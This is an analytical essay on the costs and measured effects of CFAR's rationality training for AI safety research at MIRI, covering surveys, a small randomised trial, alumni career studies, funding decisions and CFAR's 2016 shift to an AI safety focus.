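CFAR received $346,064 in contributions in 2013. If half had gone to MIRI, MIRI's surplus would have been about $1.2 million, but the extra money probably would not have produced more research results that year. Saving was reasonable for an organisation that meant to grow, and MIRI's spending more than doubled by 2015. But a lack of money was not holding up its research just after the split. Difficulty finding researchers was a likelier obstacle, as defenders of the rationality work had always maintained.

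### Net effect on research

Even when training does take something from research, it may give back more. The test is:

net effect = research gained through recruits − research forgone

As in the earlier break-even formula, recruits who would have joined anyway don't count as a gain. If a recruit works for *t* years and would have joined anyway with probability *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *t* years of work.

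Here is an invented example. Training takes four staff-years, half of which would have gone to research, so research loses two years. The training brings in one researcher, who stays for five. If there was a 50 per cent chance that this person would have joined anyway, then

net effect = 0.5 × 5 − 2 = +0.5 years.

If the chance was 80 per cent, then

net effect = 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1 year.

The break-even point is 60 per cent, but nobody can estimate such a probability closely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that. A recruit who enjoyed the course will tend to give it too much credit, while one who already read LessWrong every day may forget how vague their plan to work on AI was before the course.

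It is just as uncertain how much of the staff time would otherwise have gone to research. If only one of the four staff-years would have, the break-even point rises to 80 per cent, and if none would have, any recruit is a gain. Critics and defenders of the training could therefore agree on who attended, who was hired and what it cost, and still disagree on whether research gained overall.

The formula also gives every year of research equal value. Open Philanthropy at first guessed that extra researchers for MIRI might be worth a good deal. By the time it published its reasons for the CFAR grant, it had finished evaluating MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate", though it was still quite unsure. A funder with that opinion would see little gain in a recruit to MIRI and little loss in a year of research forgone there. It would care more about whether graduates go to other groups whose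 work it rates higher.

### Yudkowsky's and Salamon's time

Staff time was scarcer than money. In early 2011 the institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and Salamon $36,000. If both had spent all of that year on training, their pay would have been about 12 per cent of the institute's spending. But the institute could not have hired two replacements for $116,000, especially for Yudkowsky, because so few people were working on his problems.

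Soon after Muehlhauser took over, the institute had seven staff. Two of them, Salamon and Yudkowsky, were building a curriculum for the planned "Rationality Org", according to the LessWrong post *A brief summary of recent happenings at the singularity*. The others included a chief operating officer and people working on the website and the Summit. Of the three staff who had most clearly been researchers before then (Salamon, Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman), two were now working on training.

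MIRI planned to move rationality training into a separate organisation. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) explains that focusing on both AI risk and rationality education had caused "branding confusion". Salamon and Yudkowsky, with some help from Muehlhauser, had done a lot of work on plans for the new organisation. They had spent even more time writing the core lessons, testing them on different groups and revising them. In the short run, therefore, the decision to protect research took up researchers' time.

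After the split, Salamon became CFAR's executive director on a salary of $42,000. Her departure saved the institute money. Whether it also set back research depends on what she would have done if she had stayed, and in early 2011 she had been presenting the institute's ideas to academics rather than developing new theory. Yudkowsky stayed at the institute, so how he spent his time matters more.

Yudkowsky in effect defended his writing about rationality by arguing that it brought the institute recruits and supporters. Besides the donors who had found the institute through his Harry Potter story, he could have cited the Fellows programme, which had recruited many of its members through LessWrong. Staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations.

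MIRI's contributions rose from $756,000 in 2010 to $5.8 million in 2017 and $25.8 million in 2021, which is consistent with a good return on the time Yudkowsky spent writing the Sequences. Other changes may also have contributed. Several of MIRI's largest gifts came from people who had made money in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which did not exist when he finished the Sequences, and interest in AI risk was growing as AI advanced. Some of these donors may have been his readers, but a list of donors' names cannot confirm this.

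This kind of investment is also riskier than the net-effect example suggests. Suppose the two lost years belonged to someone who does twice as much research in a year as the recruit will. Research then loses the equivalent of four recruit-years. With a 50 per cent chance that the recruit would have come anyway, the net effect is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 recruit-years, and the training breaks even only if that chance was 20 per cent or less. One recruit does not justify two years of such a person's time unless the recruit is exceptional or stays much longer. Several recruits could, and a blog or novel can reach thousands of readers for each hour its author spends, which a four-day workshop cannot. Yudkowsky's writing is therefore easier to defend as an investment than his work on the curriculum.

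The institute's staff work logs would help to settle this. Its 2011 plan called for employees to keep logs that the board and executives could read, and the LessWrong post about the seven staff mentions that they were doing so. Unlike tax returns, the logs would show how many hours Yudkowsky and Salamon spent on the curriculum, but not what they would otherwise have done with those hours. Yudkowsky's main alternative at the time was his books on rationality, so each hour on the curriculum probably replaced an hour on the books and delayed his return to research by an hour.

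## Studies of what the training achieved

The months researchers spent on the curriculum could have helped AI safety in several ways. Graduates might reason better, including about AI. They might take jobs in the field that they would not otherwise have taken, or do better research if they already worked there. These effects don't always occur together. A programmer may join MIRI because she made friends at a workshop, without reasoning any better, and a graduate who does reason better may use the skill in banking. CFAR's evidence is strongest on recruitment and surprisingly thin on reasoning, which CFAR existed to teach.

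### A survey one year later

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys, a research associate at CFAR, compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers an average of 361 days later. He asked everyone who came to a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 to complete the first survey. He sent the second to the 196 who did, and 135 of them (69 per cent) completed it. Their average age at the start was 27.

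He gave the results as standardised differences:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

The standard deviation measures how widely the participants' scores were spread. A d of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the incoming group to its 62nd percentile. These are 14 of his 24 measures:

| Measure | d | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
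| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
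| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Growth mindset (belief that one can change) | 0.07 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvements, most of them small. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so it does not explain them all.

The survey also tested reasoning directly, with three sets of questions on calibration (whether people are right as often as they expect to be), anchoring (whether an irrelevant number pulls their estimates) and framing (whether the way a choice is presented changes their answer). To stop participants from repeating answers they remembered, Keys gave each question to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. Incoming participants showed no statistically significant bias on any of the three, so there was no measurable error for the workshop to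 reduce.

The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. The tempting wrong answer is that one cannot tell, since Anne might be either. Before the workshop 34 per cent got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent did. With about 60 people in each half, the margin of error on that nine-point difference is about 17 points either way, so the result is consistent with a large improvement or a slight decline.

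Keys acknowledged that the study was too small to measure biases in this population. He also wrote that it did not focus on participants' "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, or on the effect participants have on the world. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against the Singularity Institute's premise that training corrects the faults in reasoning that lead people to dismiss AI risk.

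### Why a before-and-after survey is not enough

Even for happiness and working habits, a survey of this kind measures only a total:

reported change = effect of the workshop + change that would have happened anyway + change in how people describe themselves

Participants became more satisfied with their romantic lives, mainly because the share in a relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent. The workshop may have helped, but many people aged 27 find a partner within a year without attending one.

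Self-selection makes it hard to guess how much participants would have changed without the workshop. People do not sign up for a $3,900 course at random moments. Someone who has just decided to leave a bad job might book a workshop, leave the job and be happier a year later, though she would have left anyway. Others may come because they feel stuck, and people at an unusually low point tend to recover whatever they do, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

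Following the same people over time removes one kind of self-selection bias. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni scored 0.21 higher on growth mindset than other readers. But Keys found that people arriving at workshops already scored higher than those alumni had, and that their scores had barely changed a year later. The most likely explanation is that people with this mindset are more eager to attend. Comparing only alumni with non-alumni would have made it look as if the workshop had produced the difference.

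Keys also looked for signs that his participants were improving anyway. In the general population, conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 a year at this age, compared with the increase of 0.24 he found, and average happiness does not rise during people's twenties. The time between the two surveys ranged from 190 to 564 days, and participants with longer gaps had not improved more. He asked CFAR's staff, without saying why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. The five who replied gave an average answer of 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high).

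These checks make slow, steady growth an unlikely explanation. They are less useful for ruling out a burst of change around the time participants signed up, because if the burst ended within six months, the results would be much the same after six months as after eighteen. Only the staff poll addresses that possibility, and its five guesses, which range from −4 to 3, are weak evidence.

Participants may also have learned which answers CFAR favoured. Workshops teach people to anticipate obstacles to their plans, and the survey asked how regularly they did this. That item rose by 0.48, the most of the four items in its scale. Keys thought readers should put less weight on the questions about obstacles and emotions, because the workshop could have changed which answer people thought was right without changing their behaviour. Those two questions account for at least part of the top two rows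 of the table.

The 61 people who never answered the second survey are a smaller worry. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69 per cent of the reported ones, so an effect of 0.45 would become 0.31. That effect would disappear only if they had got worse by a full standard deviation on average. Keys followed up with people from the last two workshops until 42 of 48 had replied, and the average improvement among these 42 matched that of the whole sample.

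Many participants seem to have felt better and worked somewhat better a year later. The workshop probably contributed, but it is unclear how much.

### The randomised trial of 2012

In 2012, CFAR admitted 15 applicants to its early minicamps at random and kept 17 others as a comparison group, to separate the effect of the training from changes that would have happened anyway. Its staff later wrote on LessWrong that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year. Keys reported that the trial found significant gains on brief measures of general self-efficacy and emotional stability.

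A trial with groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger, more than twice the largest figure in the table. It would almost certainly have missed a 0.19 increase in happiness, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence against CFAR. The two positive results are also doubtful, because the trial measured many outcomes, and when a small study does that, its significant results are often flukes or overestimates. Keys made this point himself and treated the later survey as a partial check. Both traits also rose in that survey, by 0.16 and 0.13.

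He explained that CFAR did not repeat the experiment because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations reliably, a simple comparison needs about 175 people in each group, although measuring everyone beforehand reduces the number. At full price, 175 postponed places come to about $680,000 in fees, and CFAR's total income in 2014 was $942,000. The decision was understandable at the time. It is less clear why nobody ran a trial after 2016, when CFAR's funder Open Philanthropy could have paid for one, though it was more interested in counting career changes.

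### What an hour of training did for forecasters

Better evidence that training can improve judgement comes from outside CFAR. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and those who took the module were consistently 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than a control group.

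The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened. In its simplest form, a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not occur, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better. Someone who says 70 per cent every time, and is right seven times in ten, averages

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

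A forecaster who says 70 per cent and is right seven times in ten has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who says 75 per cent and is right three times in four averages 0.1875, an improvement of 11 per cent. The training improved forecasts by roughly that much, or a little less, which is a good result for an hour of training.

The study also supports the institute's third premise, that training can correct faults in reasoning, better than anything CFAR published. But the training covered forecasting, which is also what the researchers measured. A school that hopes to improve people's thinking about AI by teaching them goal factoring needs the skill to transfer to a task much less like the one it teaches. Geopolitical forecasts can also be checked fairly soon. No one could have scored a 2011 forecast about the behaviour of superhuman machines, so neither the student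 nor the teacher would have known whether the lesson had worked.

### Alumni who changed direction

CFAR had more evidence of an effect on careers. In 2016 and 2017, it asked all its alumni whether their contact with CFAR had increased the good they did (CFAR, 2017). Staff read the answers and decided who had an "increase in expected impact". To qualify, a person had to be on a valuable path that was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 (18 per cent) qualified.

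About half the alumni did not fill in the survey, so the true number could well be higher, but much of the total has little to do with AI safety. The largest category was 32 donors, who could qualify by giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities. Thirteen people had worked with CFAR itself or its summer schools for teenagers, and it is circular to count that work as part of CFAR's impact. Another 28 had taken steps towards technical AI safety work but had no job in the field and no record of relevant work. The rest were 15 who had worked at or with MIRI and 19 who had worked with other organisations concerned with AI or effective altruism, from DeepMind to the charity evaluator GiveWell. These last two groups together made up about 4 per cent of alumni.

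CFAR next requested interviews with 29 of the alumni whose work it rated most highly. It excluded five because CFAR had not much affected their path, and two more did not reply or did not want a profile. The interviewers asked the other 22 what they would be doing if they had never met CFAR. This wording was sensible because politeness tends to make people say yes to "Did we help you?", while pride would lead them to answer CFAR's question by saying they would have done well anyway. Staff judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an effective altruism organisation gets from a new hire.

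Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. As far as the profiles show, CFAR mostly took people who were already concerned about AI risk and helped them act on that concern. Some became more willing to consider an unusual career, some learned to think about extinction without feeling overwhelmed, and some made friends who worked in the field. This fits badly with the theory that people dismiss AI risk, learn to reason and then take it seriously.

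In the wider survey, too, people already involved in the rationality or effective altruism communities were more likely to qualify: 32 per cent did, against 14 per cent of the rest. By CFAR's own ratings, programmes devoted to AI raised participants' impact about 3.3 times as much as ordinary workshops did. Some of that advantage must come from whom CFAR invited, since staff had considered most of the 22 especially promising when they arrived.

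The method could also miss harm. If someone left valuable work because of CFAR and now does something less useful, she would not be among the highest-impact alumni, so nobody would have interviewed her. CFAR listed this among the study's limitations.

### What recruits thought would have happened otherwise

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of named people, several of whom estimated what they would have done without CFAR (CFAR 2017). Their answers provide the probability that is required for the net-effect formula and that cannot be obtained from tax returns.

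Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research programmes, had planned to work on machine learning at Google. At a workshop in January 2015 she focused on her choice of career, and she joined MIRI that August. She estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30 to about 60 per cent. Given that he did join, this implies a chance of about 50 per cent that he would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Together, the two estimates credit CFAR with between 0.6 and 1 extra researcher. Critics who assume that CFAR made no difference ignore this evidence, though counting both hires in full would considerably overstate its contribution.

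Benya Fallenstein's case is more striking, though nobody quantified it. Before she came to a workshop in July 2013, MIRI wanted to hire her, but she was hesitant to leave her doctorate. By talking with a CFAR instructor and using goal factoring, she worked out what bothered her about leaving and found that she could fix it. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave her much of the credit for MIRI's successful turn to technical research and for his own arrival there.

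Soares also told CFAR that suitable people were so scarce from 2013 to 2016 that if any one of MIRI's researchers had not joined, its team would most likely have been smaller. If he was right, each person MIRI recruited in those years added to the field instead of just taking a place someone else would have filled.

The largest claim in the case studies concerns the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's survival. Four of its five founders were CFAR alumni, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's founding. The institute's conference on AI safety in January 2015 led to a $10 million research grant from Elon Musk. Victoria Krakovna, another founder, met Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn through a rationalist group house in Boston. One resident doubted that the house would have existed in 2013 without CFAR.

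But Tallinn was already giving money to the Singularity Institute before the first minicamp, and he and Tegmark had worked together on a conference in 2011. Krakovna herself guessed that some of the founders would have started a similar project anyway. CFAR's influence here came through friendships and shared houses. It seems to have been real, but its size is very hard to estimate.

### The Summer Fellows

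The three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme of July 2015 was a more direct test of recruitment, because CFAR ran it for MIRI and invited people who might do MIRI's research. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) lists one full-time and two part-time researchers hired from it.

The training's contribution to MIRI's hiring is easy to overstate. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced two full-time hires, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, as a result of its fundraiser and summer workshops. But MIRI (2015) reported elsewhere that Bárász had attended its earliest workshops and was the lead author of a paper on cooperation between computer programs, so he hardly needed the Fellows programme to lead him to MIRI.

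Garrabrant is the better example. He was finishing a mathematics doctorate, had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems, and was choosing between MIRI and a post in combinatorics. After the programme he finished the doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He told CFAR that without the programme he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, but might have taken the combinatorics post.

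The net-effect formula used earlier ignores the value of arriving sooner. With that included, a recruit who stays *t* years, who would have come anyway with probability *p*, and who arrives *s* years early in that case, adds

(1 − *p*) × *t* + *p* × *s*.

If Garrabrant had a 70 per cent chance of coming anyway (an invented figure, since he gave none) and stays for five years, the gain is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.85 years of research, counting half a year if he would have come anyway. Most of the gain comes from the 30 per cent chance that he would have stayed in combinatorics. Soares considered Garrabrant's main project, on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, MIRI's most important result of the previous five years, so one such hire could justify a three-week programme.

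The 2016 programme had 14 participants and lasted 16 days. CFAR's retreat took up four days, and the rest went on MIRI's research problems, forecasting practice, conversations with researchers and days off. MIRI described the programme's main purpose as teaching, with hiring as a useful by-product.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

CFAR and MIRI began a larger effort, the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, in February 2018. Each workshop lasted four days and split its time about equally between rationality and the alignment problem. CFAR (2019) reported that the series took up about a third of its staff time and said its purpose was to recruit and train programmers for alignment research.

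By December 2019, twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. MIRI had hired six, and some had gone to OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CFAR believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the cases. Three of the twelve had since left their positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists eight of these workshops in 2018. They continued at about nine a year, with around 15 participants each, so roughly 250 people had attended by the end of 2019. By then about 5 per cent had entered the field, fewer than 4 per cent with CFAR's help. That is a low rate, but each person attended for only four days, and CFAR expected some others to enter the field after a couple of years. The series stopped before anyone could see much of this delayed effect. According to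 MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, no more workshops were being actively planned as of 2023.

CFAR offered a more impressive figure for all its programmes. Of 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organisations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, 38 had attended a workshop. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, because some workshops were for people already in the field, such as one CFAR ran for MIRI researchers in November 2017. CFAR claimed a causal role in at least 15 of the 66 careers (23 per cent). If even half of those judgements were right, it played a causal role in about one in nine of these careers, which is a lot for a charity of its size. CFAR conceded that MIRI had benefited disproportionately, so anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should rate CFAR's impact lower.

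### A programme that trains researchers directly

MATS trains researchers more directly, through a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London in which participants do AI safety research under an experienced mentor, with a possible six-month extension. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, reports that 78 per cent of participants work in alignment and 75 per cent publish. Its table has no dates and does not explain who counts as working in alignment, so the figures are only a rough guide.

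MATS's 78 per cent and the four-day workshops' 5 per cent are hard to compare because the two programmes take very different people. MATS accepts between 5 and 10 per cent of applicants, most of whom presumably already want a career in the field. If 95 per cent of its successful graduates would have found such work without it, its contribution per participant would be about the same as that of the workshops. That assumption seems too pessimistic about MATS, but nobody has measured the true share.

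MATS lasts twelve weeks, or 84 days, so it uses about 108 days of participants' time for each graduate working in the field. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops used about 1,000 days in total, or 111 for each of the nine people CFAR thought they had influenced. On this crude measure the two are roughly level, even before allowing for MATS graduates who would have entered the field anyway. But MATS participants spend those weeks doing research, much of which leads to a publication, while someone who attends a workshop and returns to a software job has produced nothing for AI safety. This research output is a considerable advantage for an organisation whose aim is research, and it does not depend on guesses about what people would have done otherwise.

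### How the main funder judged the evidence

When Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to CFAR in 2016, it thought it "plausible" that workshops led people into valuable work. It cited the Future of Life Institute, the Summer Fellows, and a company that makes sending money abroad cheaper, whose founder considered CFAR influential in the company's success. It had doubts about CFAR's management and also worried that CFAR would mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, when the field needed people with that background.

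By the time of Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, CFAR had largely met its milestones for improving its operations. The funder said it would judge the new grant mainly by whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes had improved people's careers. This was a demanding standard, since CFAR acknowledged in its 2019 report that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops, and doubted that its staff or participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops.

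The 2020 grant was the last for general support. Open Philanthropy described its interest in the workshops much as it had before, as a way of connecting talented people with effective altruism and so with better careers. The end of general support should not be read as a judgement on the evidence, nor should the 2018 renewal be read as one in CFAR's favour, since the renewal rested on better administration and a promise of evidence to come.

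In these assessments, the funder looked at what careers graduates went into, not whether they reasoned better. That was a legitimate choice for a funder that wanted more people in the field, but it gave CFAR little reason to find out whether its classes improved reasoning.

### Whether researchers did better work

Almost all the evidence that the training improved research consists of researchers' own opinions. Soares estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output came from personal effectiveness its staff had gained through CFAR. MIRI had six research fellows when CFAR published this, so his estimate was equivalent to 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher. He mentioned double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for an underlying point of disagreement that would change either person's view of the main question if they changed their mind about it. Taylor thought CFAR had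 made her 15 to 20 per cent more productive, partly through an introspective exercise she used when stuck on a problem.

These people knew their own work well and had no obvious reason to flatter CFAR, although friendship may have been one. But hardly anyone can tell whether they are 10 per cent more productive than they would have been without the training. In September 2016 CFAR ran a workshop for machine learning researchers, chiefly to make them think more carefully about the effects of AI. This was the closest it came to testing the institute's original idea on the people who mattered most, and CFAR found it "difficult to assess" whether the workshop had succeeded. CFAR also passed on MIRI's report that the 2018 Summer Fellows had written up interesting ideas, although they might have had the same ideas in three weeks of ordinary work.

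Experience in other sciences is a reason for caution. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, had reached more than 27,000 people by 2017. In surveys after its workshops, participants consistently said that they had enjoyed the course and expected to use it at work. The Carpentries' *Long Term Survey Results* (2017) also mentions a general survey of boot camps and other short courses that found no measurable effect on skills or research productivity, which made the Carpentries more excited about its own longer-term results. MIRI could have compared its researchers' output before and after they attended a workshop, but with only six research fellows working on problems that take years, it could not have detected a gain of 5 to 10 per cent even if Soares was right that there was one.

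## CFAR and MIRI after they separated: later changes and insiders' accounts

The Singularity Institute spun off its rationality training into CFAR so that the institute could concentrate on AI. Four years later, CFAR adopted AI as its own cause. Salamon (2016) announced the change on 3 December in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. She had taken over as president that year from Julia Galef, another co-founder. She compared her plan to Muehlhauser's reorganisation of the institute, in which "a simple, intelligible structure" had replaced chaos.

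Salamon thought poor collective reasoning held AI safety back more than a shortage of people who endorsed it. She asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or "be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who also had bad rationality skills". CFAR would therefore focus on fairly small groups who were already concerned about humanity's survival, such as machine learning researchers who cared about the problem and effective altruists choosing careers.

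Her plan no longer relied on the idea that people who learn to reason well will turn to AI risk, because most of the new students would already have done so. But it still assumed that training improves reasoning, and CFAR had little evidence for that.

She also promised that CFAR would not use its workshops to spread its own opinions. She argued that building a safe AI was a research problem, and that nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if other people copied them. CFAR would spread thinking skills instead, which she called "Brier boosting", after the forecasting score. A commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out that a higher Brier score means worse forecasts.

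Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, Salamon listed the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR would keep. It would give students all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading, and introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. It would also avoid methods that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known", such as an exercise that persuades people only if they don't realise it is meant to. But CFAR would not divide its effort evenly among all uses of rationality, because she thought the organisation was too small to do that well.

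### Could a school with a cause teach fairly?

Many of the objectors agreed with Salamon about AI. Some thought CFAR should stay neutral because AI safety was so important, and an open focus on AI would put off people who might have been useful. One participant who had enjoyed a workshop that May was sceptical of much of MIRI's work, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI.

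Another critic imagined a CFAR devoted to deworming, the mass treatment of children for parasitic worms, whose long-term benefits researchers dispute. If learning to read scientific studies made students less enthusiastic about deworming, the staff might avoid teaching the skill. Or they might try teaching it, notice the effect, and conclude that reading studies makes people less rational. They could do either in good faith, because they would already be sure that deworming was right and would distrust any lesson that led students to doubt it.

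A defender of CFAR found it hard to imagine deworming being as important or urgent as the danger from AI. That is a reason to accept some bias in the teaching, but it doesn't reduce the bias. The defender also thought it "deeply sad" that no neutral organisation existed.

The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011. The lawyer expected that teaching a narrower group of students would hold back CFAR's methods, because people who worry about AI may think alike and instructors would learn only what those people could teach them. The lawyer also thought CFAR would struggle to find out whether a new technique was any good, because no layperson can tell whether the risk from AI has fallen, whereas anyone working on global warming can look up the average temperature.

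The lawyer thought that workshops for AI researchers might reasonably take up half of CFAR's effort, but objected to committing the other half to AI safety as well. A supporter of the change argued that full commitment had a benefit that could not be measured by counting seminars, because people at CFAR can make plans that depend on one another if they all know that everyone else is working for AI safety. The two did not reach agreement, and the lawyer attributed this to differences in personal identity.

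Some donors left. The lawyer expected to stop giving, and another donor, who had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes, offered to give more to a neutral replacement than to CFAR. A third planned to keep giving. The donations were modest, and the change brought CFAR closer to what Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, was paying for. The lost donations are therefore not evidence that Salamon acted against CFAR's financial interests.

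### One organisation or two

One commenter suggested that CFAR keep its name and general teaching while a new body took on reasoning about AI, much as Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell without replacing it. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for a good stand-alone rationality organisation. She said Galef would be starting a small spin-off called Convergence, which would take no position on AI and would bring effective altruists together with people in technology and academia to work through disagreements. The commenter thought this too specialised to meet the concern, and added that a split would probably be easier early on than later.

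Another reader proposed imagining two copies of CFAR that start with the same team, one teaching rationality in general and the other serving AI safety. They work separately for two years, and then each writes a curriculum for the other. If the general CFAR writes the better course for AI researchers, specialising was a mistake.

This experiment would show how much a course for AI researchers should differ from a course for anyone else, which both sides needed to know, but nobody could run it. If the courses should hardly differ, CFAR gained little by narrowing its audience except a better choice of students. A reader of *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* asked Salamon what CFAR had learned about this, and was surprised that general principles for finding the truth should need a particular use at all.

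### Did CFAR reverse the earlier broadening?

CFAR's stated aim narrowed, but its activities changed much less, at least at first. Salamon told a worried reader that the general workshops would continue and get about as much development time as before, both because she valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and because CFAR still depended on workshop revenue for part of its budget. CFAR had been running programmes for MIRI since 2015, but the big shift in staff time came only in 2018, with the workshops for programmers.

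Salamon had held this aim since CFAR's early years. In a later discussion on LessWrong, she recalled that the first minicamps of 2012 had included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme, but it remained a substantial motive for her, though she thought Galef and some of the others did not share it. It affected whom she wanted to admit and what she wanted to teach. For example, she pushed for classes on Bayesian probability because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI. It also made her want to keep control of the organisation.

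Galef and Valentine Smith had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. In a footnote to her December 2016 follow-up, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up" with both of them. She blamed a lack of planning rather than deviousness, as when someone promises a friend to finish a project by Tuesday and then doesn't.

Whether CFAR changed its mission in 2016 therefore depends on which founder's view of the mission one starts from. Salamon had held the newly announced aim throughout. Galef and Smith had joined an organisation with a different aim, which CFAR no longer pursued. The announcement was a pivot by the usual definition, since CFAR published it with reasons, but Salamon had been guiding the organisation by that aim for four years before donors heard about it.

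CFAR's communications gave donors some reason to be confused. Salamon later conceded that CFAR should have chosen a better name and written clearer fundraising posts. She wrote that people had given it money and praise when it sounded as if it would do everything, and that she had not corrected the impression. The announcement was also unclear. Salamon added a note that began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety", then deleted it when a reader objected to the framing. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* complained of jargon, and one thought the statement read more like Salamon's personal thoughts about CFAR's identity.

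CFAR remained a teaching organisation after the change, but it now aimed to teach a narrower group of people. It did not return to the Singularity Institute's original work.

### How classes survived

In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had not made more progress on an art of rationality that would help people with hard problems such as AI risk. The post began as a reply to another LessWrong user, and she called it "personal guesswork".

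She began with a problem she thought most self-help movements had faced. People who change how their minds work are altering the faculties they would need to notice a mistake. She had heard several stories of adults who had decided as children never to get angry, and had only cut themselves off from the feeling. Participants wanted to belong, instructors wanted influence, and organisations wanted recruits whose behaviour they could predict. These motives made such mistakes more likely, and she thought people could act on them without being aware of it.

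Her next explanation, and the most relevant to mission creep, is that CFAR did not check nearly enough whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the classroom. CFAR kept or dropped a class according to whether the staff found it convincing, whether students liked it and seemed changed by it, and whether the staff approved of the changes. The staff sometimes looked again months or years later. CFAR had no safeguard as strong as one Yudkowsky had once recommended, that teachers of rationality should also do something difficult in another field and earn at least as much respect for that as for their teaching.

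An instructor may wait months for an unclear answer about whether a class helps people with their research, but she can find out in an evening whether her friends enjoyed it. She can end up spending her week on the quick check without ever deciding against the slow one. Salamon thought the same thing happened among staff, and that those who skipped the slow checks drew more of their colleagues' attention.

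CFAR had planned to measure more, but when money was short it put selling workshop places ahead of finding out what the workshops did. *Metrics and Milestones*, part of its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, promised to devise clear metrics related to CFAR's mission within six months. Without the grant, CFAR expected that its executives would spend much of their time selling places and that it would reach only about 15 per cent of its milestones on time.

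Salamon had hoped to test techniques by whether they helped participants reach their own goals, such as doing well in graduate school, careers or relationships. But she came to think that in most such areas people can feel they are making progress by managing how they appear to others and to themselves. A mathematical proof either works or doesn't, but someone can go some way towards being seen as a good scientist without doing good science.

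AI safety should have been a better test, and she cared about it a great deal, but it took too long to see whether a class had helped. She had plenty of information about whether a workshop had moved people towards careers in AI safety, whether they admired the staff, and whether they seemed likely to defer to MIRI. She believes the way she responded to this information made CFAR's work worse.

A training programme may drift from its purpose even if it counts the people it sends into the original work. CFAR did count them, and its main funder asked it to. According to Salamon, wanting recruits gave the staff a reason to prefer classes that changed people's minds in one direction, which she distinguishes sharply from classes that helped people think. Counting recruits is still better than surveying satisfaction, but it needs a second measure, such as the quality of the recruits' later research.

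She gave examples from the workshops for programmers, which CFAR ran partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI kept some of its research secret, so she wanted participants to judge it by the quality of thinking they saw in the room. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept opinions to herself when they might look foolish. She also chose some classes partly to make the staff seem competent. At the time she thought she was giving participants true evidence, but she had worked backwards from wanting them to trust her and MIRI.

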